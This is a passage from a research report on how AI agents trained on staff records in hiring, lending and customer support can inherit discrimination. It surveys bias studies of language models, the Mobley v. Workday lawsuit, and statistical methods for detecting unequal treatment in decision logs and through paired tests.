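To mask the clues, the researchers hid the names and the words that most influenced the predictions, such as "husband" and "children", then trained the network again on the same biased scores. Women again made up about half of the shortlist. The other method left the text alone and added a second network that predicted the applicant's gender from the first network's internal signals. Training rewarded the first network for making this prediction harder. This method left a wider gender gap than masking did, but it found more of the best applicants than even the version trained on fair scores.

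The experiment made bias easier to remove because the invented men and women were equally qualified, so hiding gender took away no useful information. In real résumés, gender is correlated with career history, and models in the studies of anonymized résumés described earlier could often still recover it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a screener will learn bias from its labels than that masking a few words will remove it.

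### What a language model brings to a résumé

A language model can also treat applicants unequally before it sees any employer's records. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was typical of Black or White Americans. The models had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

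GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given how many models were tested.

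The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Differences within a generation are also large. Of two Llama models that Meta released in 2024, the smaller favored Black names by 3 points and the larger by a statistically insignificant 0.16. The researchers also turned off reasoning in the GPT-5 models and allowed only a one-word answer, so an agent that weighs a full application might behave differently. In the lending tests described earlier, several models released in 2024 recommended worse terms for Black applicants, so the hiring results don't carry over to other decisions.

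Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, looked for the source of these preferences. They tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's gender, race and disability outright. Models that had undergone post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often than those without a disability.

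The researchers then compared ten raw models with their post-trained versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396 percent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 percent, and the penalty for disability by 152 percent. These percentages are large partly because the raw models' effects were small. They imply that women's advantage grew from about 3 to 13 percent, Black candidates' from 2 to 10 percent, and the disability penalty from 3 to 8 percent.

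Before post-training, the models barely responded to anything in the applications, including qualifications, so they had little room to treat groups differently. Post-training increased the weight on qualifications by 235 to 352 percent. The effects of gender and race grew somewhat more than that, so their growth isn't just a by-product of the models paying more attention to the application. The disability penalty grew less, so its growth could be just a by-product.

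Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled candidates fared differently because of the post-training data. In the safety-related examples used to train one open model, Olmo 3, material advocating equal standing for disabled people was 34 percent rarer than such material about gender and 40 percent rarer than that about race. This fits the results, but the researchers didn't retrain the model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty would disappear.

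Human employers had a different pattern of bias. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, employers gave Black applicants 32 percent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 percent fewer. If an employer with this bias fine-tuned a current model on its past decisions, the racial preference in those decisions would be the opposite of the model's existing one.

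### Why an audit of the base model says little about a fine-tuned copy

A model that has passed an audit like Gao and colleagues' may no longer pass after an employer fine-tunes it on its own recruiters' decisions, because behavior cloning rewards the model for matching those decisions, whatever it did before.

Suppose a model invites 25 percent of applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, and two companies fine-tune it on their recruiters' past decisions. The first company's recruiters invited 30 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, while the second company's invited 25 percent of each. If there are enough records and they reveal each applicant's group, the first company gets an agent with a 10-point gap and the second gets an agent with none. The results would be the same if the original model had favored group B. With few records or light training, each agent would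 stay closer to the original model, so an audit of that model would be more useful to the company.

A model can also pass an audit while recognizing every name in it, and a small change can then be enough for the clues in those names to affect decisions. In Peña and colleagues' experiment, the same unaltered language model led to either a balanced shortlist or a mostly male one, depending on the scores used to train a small network on top of it. In Wang and colleagues' matched pairs, further training also changed how the same model treated each group.

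As in lending, no published study appears to have audited a language model before and after fine-tuning it on real staff decisions. Peña and colleagues used language models and a deliberate bias, but the applicants and scores were invented. Li and colleagues used a conventional statistical model to imitate real recruiters and study the quality of their choices. Cowgill's field experiment, described earlier, used an algorithm trained on real decisions but didn't measure how much bias it inherited. It is therefore unknown how much of a real recruiting team's unequal treatment a fine-tuned language model would copy.

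### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent lawsuit over AI hiring tools includes an allegation of this kind of copying. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Mobley alleges in the 2024 complaint that if Workday's tools detect that an employer disfavors members of a protected class, they recommend fewer such candidates to that employer. He makes this claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know firsthand. The quick rejections suggest that software made or prompted the decision, but they don't show that it learned from past choices, because software that follows a fixed rule can reject people just as fast.

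No court has decided whether the allegation is true. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the disparate-impact claims, which let the case continue. She reasoned, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation of biased training data, supported a "plausible inference" that the algorithms were rejecting Mobley. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (United States District Court, Northern District of California, 2025) links the allegation about employers' preferences to a feature named Workday Assessment Connector. Workday replied, without submitting evidence, that this feature only connects employers to other companies' tools.

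The order defers the question of whether any disparity comes from the employers' preferences or from Workday's own algorithms. To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. They could win without proving what the tools learned from or that the tools copied anyone's decisions.

In June 2026 Lin let most of the plaintiffs' newer claims proceed. These include a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday calls the lawsuit's claims false and says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

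Leaving out protected traits would not stop a tool from copying an employer's past choices, as the postcode example showed, but matching skills might. Workday also says one of its features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. If the feature does nothing else, it doesn't imitate past choices, although it could still produce a disparity between groups.

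The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday's filing lists the disputed features as Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, but not the Assessment Connector. Workday argues that two different companies built the three features, using different training data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. The hearing on the age group is set for March 9, 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

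## What does the evidence from customer support show?

Support staff regularly decide whether to answer a message, how warmly to write and when to bend a rule. Unequal treatment is harder to notice in these small decisions than in loan refusals, because a customer who gets no reply rarely learns that someone else got one. Several field studies found that staff do treat people unequally, which is a necessary condition for an agent to copy that treatment from them.

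### Who gets an answer

*Racial Bias in Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2022) analyzed more than 57,000 complaints to major US airlines on Twitter. The airlines answered fewer than half. African American customers were less likely to get a reply than similar White customers (12 percent less likely, according to Pitt Business). Asian and Hispanic customers fared no differently from White customers. If the 12 percent is relative and the airlines answered, say, 45 percent of White customers, they answered about 40 percent of similar Black customers.

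The gap disappeared when no profile photo revealed the customer's race, so the staff seem to have reacted to the photo rather than the complaint. An agent that receives the photo with each complaint could therefore copy the whole gap, while one that receives only the text would have to guess race from the writing. If it guessed correctly for 70 percent of customers, the arithmetic of the refund example implies that less than one of the 5 points would remain. The researchers recommend hiding profile photos from staff, which would also keep the bias out of later logs.

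The complaints might still have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Experiments avoid this problem by sending the same message under different names. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2017), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed 19,079 school districts, libraries, sheriffs and other local offices in the United States in spring 2015. Each email asked a simple question, such as when the office was open or which documents a parent needed to enroll a child. The sender's name was typical of either White Americans (Jake Mueller or Greg Walsh) or Black Americans (DeShawn Jackson or Tyrone Washington).

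The offices answered almost 72 percent of the emails with White-sounding names and almost 4 percentage points fewer of those with Black-sounding names. The gap was particularly large at sheriffs' offices. Replies to Black-sounding names were also less likely to be cordial. In a second wave of emails, the researchers mentioned the sender's occupation, to check whether the gap arose because officials assumed that Black senders were poorer. The results suggest that hostility to Black people was an important cause of the gap.

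This kind of discrimination also appears in private businesses such as airlines and hotels, even though they face more competition than public offices and economic theory predicts that competition will wear it down. Sovern, in *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service*, quotes researchers who emailed about 6,000 US hotels from 12 invented accounts to ask for restaurant recommendations. Hotel staff were significantly more likely to reply when the account had a typically White name.

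### What unequal service looks like in a log

Whether an agent can learn any of this depends on what the log contains and on the agent's job.

| Unequal service | Trace in the log | What an agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | A message with nothing after it | Whom to ignore |
| Delay | The times of the message and the reply | Whom to put at the back of the queue |
| Colder tone | The wording of the reply | The same wording |
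| Escalation | A transfer to a supervisor or specialist | Whose problems to pass on |
| Discretionary refund | An amount, perhaps with a reason | Whom to pay |

A developer who wants an assistant to draft replies might train it on pairs of messages and replies, which would leave out ignored complaints. If trained this way on the airlines' log, the assistant would draft an answer for everyone, which would remove the gap in replies, though it could still learn a colder tone. An agent that decides which messages to answer has to learn from the ignored ones too, so it could copy the gap.

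Delay may also matter less once software answers everybody within seconds, unless the agent arranges the queue for human staff. The available evidence shows small gaps. The Washington Times (2026) describes a study by Yidan Sun, Daiqi He and Mayank Kejriwal of about 1.27 million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator that forwards complaints to the companies concerned. Military service members were less likely than the general public to get a timely response, by at most 1.8 percentage points, after adjusting for state, product, year and neighborhood disadvantage. But responses are recorded only as timely or not, so this measure can miss differences in speed among replies that met the deadline. The email experiments provide no evidence on escalation, because they tested only the response to a first inquiry.

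The evidence on refunds is clearer. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025) covers nearly two million complaints to the same regulator. Customers whose complaints succeeded received an average of $1,470. Customers with more income and education more often asked for a refund outright, alleged fraud and sent supporting documents, and companies responded better to them. An earlier analysis by Haendler found that complaints from low-income and Black zip codes were 30 percent less likely to result in a refund, and that neither the products involved nor the quality of the complaints explained the difference.

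If people got refunds because they asked for them, an agent that copied the companies would reward customers who know how to ask, much as the precedents in Neo4j's refund example could reward fluent writers. A company can defend wanting documents, but it would struggle to defend keeping a wrongly charged fee because the customer complained without asking for a refund. If the quality of the complaints doesn't explain the gap, the gap looks more like unequal treatment by the companies, and an agent could continue it by using zip code as a proxy.

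### Learning from top performers

A company may want an assistant that copies its best employees rather than its average ones. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a tool designed to do this. It used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to suggest replies that technical-support workers at a large business-software company could use, edit or ignore.

The tool's developer fine-tuned it on past conversations labeled with outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. Conversations by top performers counted for more. A simple way to do this is to multiply each record's term in the cloning objective by a weight $w_i$:

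$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The weights determine how much the assistant learns from each worker's habits, including any unequal treatment of customers. Suppose a team has ten workers with equal numbers of customers. The two top performers offer a goodwill credit to 60 percent of customers from group A and 40 percent from group B, while the other eight offer it to half of each group. An assistant that copied the whole team with equal weights would have a gap of 4 percentage points between the groups. If the top performers' conversations counted three times as much, the gap would be 8.6 points. The weighting would instead narrow the gap if the top performers treated the groups equally and the other workers did not.

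The measures companies often use to pick top performers could miss unfairness. The company in the study measured speed, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. People from underrepresented ethnic and racial groups tend to rate poor service less harshly than White people do, according to research described in InfoNegocios Miami's *People of color get so used to discrimination in stores*. A worker who served those customers badly might therefore lose little in satisfaction scores and still rank among the best.

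Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied data on 5,172 workers. With the tool, workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour, and the average conversation shortened by 3.7 minutes from 43. The share of problems solved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The weakest workers improved most, and their messages became more like those of the strongest.

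That last result probably made service more even in one respect. The company assigned each customer to whichever worker was free, so with the tool, the quality of a customer's service depended less on luck. But the tool would not have removed a bias that the top performers shared.

The main results are also monthly averages over all of a worker's customers, so they could improve even if some customers got worse service. For example, the company would have seen the same 1.3-point rise in problems solved if the rate had risen 2 points for 90 percent of its customers and fallen 5 points for the other 10 percent. Nothing suggests that this happened, but neither faster service nor steady satisfaction scores could rule it out.

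### Language models that grade the staff

Companies also use language models to grade support workers. Human reviewers typically check fewer than 5 percent of conversations, while a model can check them all. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested for unfair treatment of the workers, rather than the customers, by checking whether the grades depend on things that shouldn't matter.

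The researchers gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Llama, 3,000 real transcripts from 12 industries. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the worker had avoided helping the customer. The researchers then changed one detail and asked again. Some changes altered the worker's name, pronouns or phrasing, while others added background information, such as the customer's status or notes from the worker's earlier coaching. The table gives the average share of judgments that flipped.

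| Change | Judgments that flipped |
|---|---|
| None (same transcript graded again) | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name suggesting another religion | 6.3% |
| Name and pronouns of the other gender | 6.8% |
| Name and phrases suggesting another religion | 9.2% |
| Customer's status, such as VIP or new subscriber | 9.6% |
| Name and phrases suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7% |
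| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

Across all the changes, the models' average flip rates ranged from 5.4 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13 percent for a small Llama model. Some of these flips were noise, since DeepSeek-R1 flipped about 11 percent of its judgments after a change but also 9 percent when nothing had changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped at a similar rate after changes but did not flip without them, so its flips were responses to the changes.

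Flip rates measure how often irrelevant details change a grade, but they don't show whether those changes disadvantage one group. If six judgments in 100 flip when a name changes, all six could count against the same group, or three could go each way and leave the groups' pass rates equal.

Another weakness of the results for ethnic phrases is that the added phrases can make a worker sound rude. In one example, the researchers made a worker sound like a White American by adding "howdy folks" and a remark that the customer's story of a scam was "a dime a dozen". A fair reviewer might mark the worker down for that remark. Human checkers agreed that 98 percent of such rewritten transcripts kept their meaning, but a transcript can keep its meaning and still become ruder.

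The researchers also told eight of the models to ignore the worker's identity, background information and style of speech. The flip rate fell in most of them, with the largest drop, 4.2 points, in Llama 4 Maverick, but it rose by 0.3 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the eight models became reliable with these instructions.

### How grades could reach customers

These grades could affect customers if a company used them to choose the conversations that train its next assistant, though the study did not test this. If a grader marked down workers who switch briefly into Spanish, the company would discard some conversations in which Spanish-speaking customers got good help, and the assistant would have fewer examples of how to help them. If a grader gave higher grades for the same work when the customer was a VIP, conversations with VIPs would make up a larger share of the training data.

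The effect would depend on how selective the company is. Suppose the grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one small group of workers is unfairly graded 3 points too low. If the company keeps the best 70 percent of all conversations, it keeps 59 percent of that group's, so the group loses about a sixth of its examples. If the company keeps only the best 5 percent, it keeps 2.6 percent of the group's, so the group loses about half. The unfairness would affect only the workers, and customers wouldn't notice it, unless those workers' conversations contained something the others lacked, such as a second language.

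### What a direct test would need

Nobody appears to have published a study that trained a support agent on a company's real logs and measured how much unequal treatment of customers it inherited. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) came fairly close in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*. They studied 176,942 complaints about bank accounts, 15 percent of which ended in a payment to the customer. They trained a conventional model to predict which complaints led to a payment, using the company, the state and the customer's description of the problem. The model ranked a complaint that led to a payment above one that didn't 78 percent of the time.

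The paper treats payment as a sign that the bank had made an error serious enough to merit compensation. But the bank decides whether to pay, so a customer it wrongly refused gets the same label as one with no case. The wording of a complaint can also influence that decision. The paper cites Sang and Bae, who found that complaints written with ChatGPT's help were more likely to win relief. The model was built to predict payments, so its accuracy can't show whether the banks paid similar customers equally.

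A direct test would need a log that includes ignored messages, waiting times, transfers and refunds. The test would also need whatever the staff could see or hear, such as photos and voices, and the facts that ought to matter, such as the customer's contract and the refund policy. Researchers would need to know each customer's group but keep it out of the agent's data. They would then compare how the staff, the trained agent, and the same language model before it was trained on the log decided the same new cases.

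The test would also need many cases because the gaps in this field are small. At the reply rates Giulietti and colleagues found, researchers comparing different customers would need about 2,000 from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the staff's 4-point gap. They would need about 8,000 from each group to detect an agent that had inherited half of that gap.

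## How can unequal treatment be found in the records before training?

A retailer can see in its decision log that it refused a customer from group B, but not what it would have decided if the same customer had belonged to group A. Every method of searching old records for unequal treatment therefore relies on comparisons with other people's cases, and the result depends on which people the analyst picks.

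Suppose three shops each approve 80 percent of refund claims from group A and 60 percent from group B.

| Claims | Have a receipt | Approved with receipt | Approved without | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, all three shops | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Group B, shoe shop | 50% | 85% | 35% | 60% |
| Group B, toy shop | 40% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Group B, bookshop | 30% | 95% | 45% | 60% |

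The raw gap is 20 points at every shop. Among claims with the same paperwork, it shrinks to 5 points at the shoe shop and vanishes at the toy shop. At the bookshop it reverses, because the staff there are slightly more generous to group B.

### Regression and its two opposite errors

When dozens of factors might matter, analysts usually fit a regression that estimates how approval varies with each recorded factor and with group membership. They read the group's coefficient as the difference in treatment between people who match on all the recorded factors. Bhutta and colleagues compared mortgage applicants in roughly this way.

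The method assumes that the data include every legitimate factor the staff used. If the toy shop's software had no field for receipts, a regression would show a 20-point gap even though the staff had treated everyone alike. At the bookshop, it would even get the direction of the gap wrong. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

An analyst can also miss unequal treatment by controlling for a variable that already reflects it. Suppose clerks at a furniture shop mark some claims as suspicious before deciding on them. Groups A and B submit equally good claims, but the clerks mark 20 percent of A's and 50 percent of B's. They then approve 90 percent of unmarked claims and 30 percent of marked ones, regardless of group. Overall, they approve 78 percent of A's claims and 60 percent of B's. A regression that controls for the mark shows no gap, because the clerks treat the groups differently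 only when marking claims.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this second error with a U.S. case. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that the diploma had little to do with the job. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have made the racial gap in promotions look smaller by treating the disputed requirement as legitimate.

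Often it isn't obvious which error is the greater danger. A postcode may tell a lender something real about risk, and it may also be a proxy for race. Jung and colleagues propose to let such a factor count only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision is supposed to depend on. The analyst first uses everything in the records, including race, to estimate each person's chance $\mu$ of that outcome, such as repaying a loan. The analyst then compares people with the same $\mu$:

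$$\Pr(\text{approved}) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\bigl(\theta_{\text{group}} + g(\mu)\bigr)$$

Here $g$ describes how approval depends on the estimated chance, $\theta$ is the difference in treatment between groups, and $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ turns the sum into a probability. The last step calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the answer. In data on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated chance of carrying one. The gap was substantially larger than in a regression with all the usual controls.

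This approach needs a clear, measurable objective and records of outcomes, so it can't be used on a log that contains only decisions. The recorded outcomes are usually selective labels.

Regression can also miss unequal treatment when earlier software made some of the decisions in the log. Coots and colleagues point out that a regression controlling for all of a model's inputs will show no effect of race if the model never sees race, because race doesn't help predict the model's decisions once those inputs are known. The model could still have used the inputs as proxies for race.

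### Situation testing

A regression gives one figure for the whole log, but a manager may also want to know which individual decisions look wrong. Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted a legal technique for this purpose. For each woman in a loan log, for example, the software finds the $k$ women and the $k$ men whose records most resemble hers, then subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's:

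$$\Delta p = p_{\text{women}} - p_{\text{men}}$$

If the bank refused 9 of the 15 nearest women and 3 of the 15 nearest men, the difference in refusal rates, $\Delta p$, is 40 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If it refused 6 of the women and 3 of the men, the difference is 20 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Situation testing needs the same legitimate factors in the data as regression. It also needs a sensible measure of similarity. The usual measure scales the difference on each feature from 0 to 1 and takes the average, so a trivial feature counts as much as an important one. In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, Zhang, Wu and Wu instead use causal inference to choose the similar cases.

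A woman and a man on the same salary may not be comparable. If women earn less because of discrimination elsewhere, she may have had to achieve more than he did to reach that salary. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) therefore adjusts the woman's record before looking for comparable men.

The method needs a causal model, a set of equations for how group membership affects the other features. The demonstration uses 5,000 invented loan applicants, among whom being a woman lowers a person's salary by $15,000 on average and their bank balance by $5,700. The bank never sees anyone's sex and approves everyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. Under the equations, that total averages $250,000 for men and $206,500 for women.

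Take a woman earning $35,000 whom the bank refused.

1. The equations separate the part of her salary and balance that comes from her sex from the part that comes from everything else about her.
2. The analyst changes her sex to male and keeps everything else.
3. The equations produce the finances she would then have had, which include a salary of $50,796.

For each woman, the method compares the 15 women whose finances are closest to hers with the 15 men whose finances are closest to her adjusted finances. It flagged 288 of the 1,712 women as possible victims of discrimination, while ordinary situation testing flagged only 55. For the women that only the new method flagged, the bank had refused 92 percent of the women and 99 percent of the men with similar finances, but only 5 percent of the men whose finances were close to the adjusted ones.

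The bank's rule gives the same answer to any man and woman with the same finances, so even the 55 cases are not evidence that it treated identical people differently. They arise because the nearest men earned about $1,800 more on average than the women in the comparison, which is enough to affect decisions close to the cutoff. The 288 cases show that the bank relies on figures that a person's sex has already influenced, though Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that a bank could justify using income anyway. A company that wants to know whether its own staff were unfair would learn more from ordinary situation testing with close matches.

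The adjusted version also depends on a causal model that can't be confirmed from the log. Here the researchers knew the equations because they had written them, but in a real dispute the parties would have to agree on some. When the researchers applied the method to records of real law school applicants, using their own admissions rule, it flagged 256 non-white applicants, compared with 33 for ordinary situation testing. For women, the two methods flagged almost the same number, 78 and 77.

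That test also revealed a problem with checking one trait at a time. When the researchers tested race and sex separately and required both results to be positive, they found signs of discrimination against only eight non-white women. They found signs of it against 130 when they tested non-white women as a separate group.

### Outcome tests

An outcome test compares how people from different groups fared after approval. The economist Gary Becker reasoned that if loans to a minority are repaid more often than other loans, the lender has probably demanded more of that minority. In the earlier hiring example, 80 percent of the recruits from group B succeeded, compared with 60 percent from group A, which is evidence that the manager held group B to a higher standard.

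Becker's argument concerns people at the margin, whom the lender only just approved, but most records give averages over everyone approved. Jung and colleagues show how these averages can mislead. Suppose white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99 or 50. A bank that approves everyone above 90 percent will see 95 percent of its white borrowers repay and 99 percent of its Black borrowers. This looks like discrimination against Black applicants under the outcome test, although the bank applied the same threshold to everyone. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* and found that this problem can produce misleading results in practice too.

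Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, fix the outcome test by combining it with raw approval rates. They prove that if staff approved a group less often and its approved members succeeded more often, then staff held that group to a higher standard. The proof assumes that the group's share of people at each chance of success either keeps rising or keeps falling as that chance rises.

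Under the condition, one group has better prospects overall. If both groups faced the same bar, that group would be approved more often and its approved members would succeed more often. A group with both a lower approval rate and a higher success rate must therefore have faced a higher bar. The manager in the hiring example hired group B half as often as group A, and so fails this combined test. The test is inconclusive when the two rates suggest a higher bar for different groups, as in the example with 99 percent repayment when Black applicants are approved more often.

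The condition can fail when staff find one group easier to assess than the other, because the estimated chances in that group are then more spread out. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender applies the same approval threshold to two groups. It approves 50 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second, and 62 percent of borrowers in the first group repay, compared with 67 percent in the second. The combined test would wrongly indicate that this lender discriminates. However, Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and police searches.

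### Differences between decision-makers

An organization can examine borderline cases more directly if it assigns cases to staff at random. Suppose a strict loan examiner lends to 60 of 100 applicants and a lenient one lends to 70 of another 100. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants alike on average, so the extra ten borrowers are the ones the examiners would disagree about. If the lenient examiner's loans earn £18,000 and the strict one's earn £16,000, those ten borrowers brought in £2,000, or £200 each. An analyst can repeat the calculation for each group and compare the results.

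In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) compared the profits from marginal borrowers, those only just approved, at a British lender that made small loans at very high interest. Their data covered 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners. Branches assigned applicants to examiners by rotation, though immigrants generally went to examiners who shared their background. Marginal immigrant borrowers earned the lender £570 more than marginal native-born ones, nearly four times as much. Marginal older borrowers earned it £347 more than marginal younger ones, while profits from marginal men and women did not differ. So the examiners had held immigrant and older applicants to a stricter standard. Ordinary regressions on the same data suggested much less bias.

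The bias may have come from the examiners' bonuses more than from prejudice. The bonuses fell when a borrower defaulted within the first few months, and did not depend on long-run profit. Immigrant and older borrowers missed early payments more often than others who were equally profitable in the end. When the researchers used early default as the measure of success, the bias disappeared. A company that audited this log against the examiners' own target would therefore have found no bias, and an agent that copied the examiners would have kept turning away good customers.

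The calculation is valid only if examiners affect profit solely by approving or refusing loans, which is plausible here because they couldn't set the amount or the interest rate. Lenient examiners must also approve anyone a strict examiner would, a condition that fails if an examiner who is generous overall is harsh toward one group. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to such studies, also warns that a standard estimator becomes unreliable when there are many decision-makers, and recommends a corrected one.

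Unequal treatment can also come mainly from a few people. Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned loan requests to loan officers at Chilean banks and found that requests from women were 18.3 percent less likely to be approved. Most of the difference came from a subset of biased officers. If a log identifies the officer, an analyst can calculate a gap for each one, but small caseloads make these figures unreliable. An unbiased officer who approves half of applicants and handles 100 from each group has about a one in twenty chance of showing a gap of 14 points or more by luck. Comparing officers also can't reveal a bias they all share.

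The same issue arises when a company pays people to score examples for a model. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022), a Brookings Institution working paper, describes a study of 926 people in the United States and 1,133 in India. Each person watched, heard or read three job interviews drawn at random from the same set of 100, and rated how likely they would be to hire each candidate. In both countries, people who relied more on their feelings gave higher scores, as did people who always sought the best option instead of settling for a good one.

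A generous grader who adds a point to every score harms a group only if that grader sees more of one group than another. A grader's trait would be evidence of unequal treatment if its effect on scores depended on who the candidate is. The paper mentions one such trait, graders' belief in their own cultural superiority, which interacted strongly with the candidate's gender in India but not in the United States.

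The paper also concludes that an AI interview scorer corrects several of these human biases, but its method can't establish this. Teodorescu and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company that makes the scorer, subtracted each human score from the AI's score and found that the effects of the graders' traits reversed. But the AI gives a candidate the same score whoever the human grader is. If trusting graders score candidates half a point higher, the difference between the AI's score and theirs must be half a point lower. Replacing the AI's scores with a random number for each candidate would produce the same reversal. The paper also proposes a method for measuring the AI's own bias, which it calls preliminary, but the method assumes that this bias is the same for every candidate, so it can't detect a bias against one group.

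### What the log has to contain

These methods are limited by the quality of the records, which companies seldom keep with an audit in mind. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that US lenders have basic anti-discrimination practices largely absent in other fields, but vary widely in how they test for discrimination.

The log needs to include refusals as well as approvals. Without them, there is no way to calculate an approval rate or match approved customers with similar people who were refused. Ideally, the log would also record what later happened to the people refused. Academic publishing sometimes makes this possible. *Bias at the Borderline* (Card et al., 2026) audited peer review using papers near the acceptance threshold, where a public record of rejections let researchers follow the rejected papers too. Lenders and the police have no comparable public record.

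Each entry should record who made the decision and how the case reached them, because comparisons between colleagues mean little if one of them gets all the difficult cases. It should also preserve the facts as they were at the time, whatever the decision. The British lender's examiners asked about earnings only when they expected to approve the loan, so earnings were missing for many applicants they refused. Dobbie and colleagues therefore left earnings out of their main analysis. An agent trained on the same log could learn to associate a blank earnings field with refusal.

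Finally, the analyst needs to know who belongs to which group. US lenders outside the mortgage market generally can't record an applicant's race, so auditors estimate it from surname and address. Mistakes put some people in the wrong group, which can hide part of the gap. If the estimate is right for 80 percent of people in each of two equally large groups, a true gap of 25 points appears as 15. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that such estimates understated the racial gap in small business loan approvals by 43 percent. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), the gap was 1.4 percentage points with the usual estimate and 2.3 with one based on images of the applicants.

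Greenwald and colleagues found that errors in estimated race vary with people's economic circumstances, which also affect whether they get a loan. An auditor therefore can't use the error rate alone to scale the measured gap back up, as they could if the errors were random. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note that little is known about how standard regression tests behave when the estimates are wrong, even though regulators increasingly rely on estimated race.

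## How can an agent be tested by changing only a person's group?

An auditor can submit the same refund claim to an agent under two names and compare the decisions, rather than search a log for two customers who happened to be nearly alike. This works as long as the agent keeps no record of the first run, whereas a human clerk would remember the first decision.

### How a paired test works

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five language models this way. The models read descriptions of emergency-room patients and rated how urgently each patient needed care. Such a test has five steps.

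1. The auditor collects real cases, because invented ones may include too few close calls for a name to tip. Young and Matthews based 9,368 descriptions on the records of a Boston hospital.
2. The auditor changes the signal of group membership and nothing else. The hospital's records had no names, so Young and Matthews added them, choosing male and female names from the same racial group so that the swap would not also change the patient's apparent race. They left out 22 patients whose complaints were specific to one sex.
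3. The agent handles each version, and some versions more than once, to show how often its answer changes when nothing else has. Young and Matthews put this noise at 0.4 percent.
4. The auditor counts the pairs with different answers, separately for each direction.
5. A significance test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance between the two directions.

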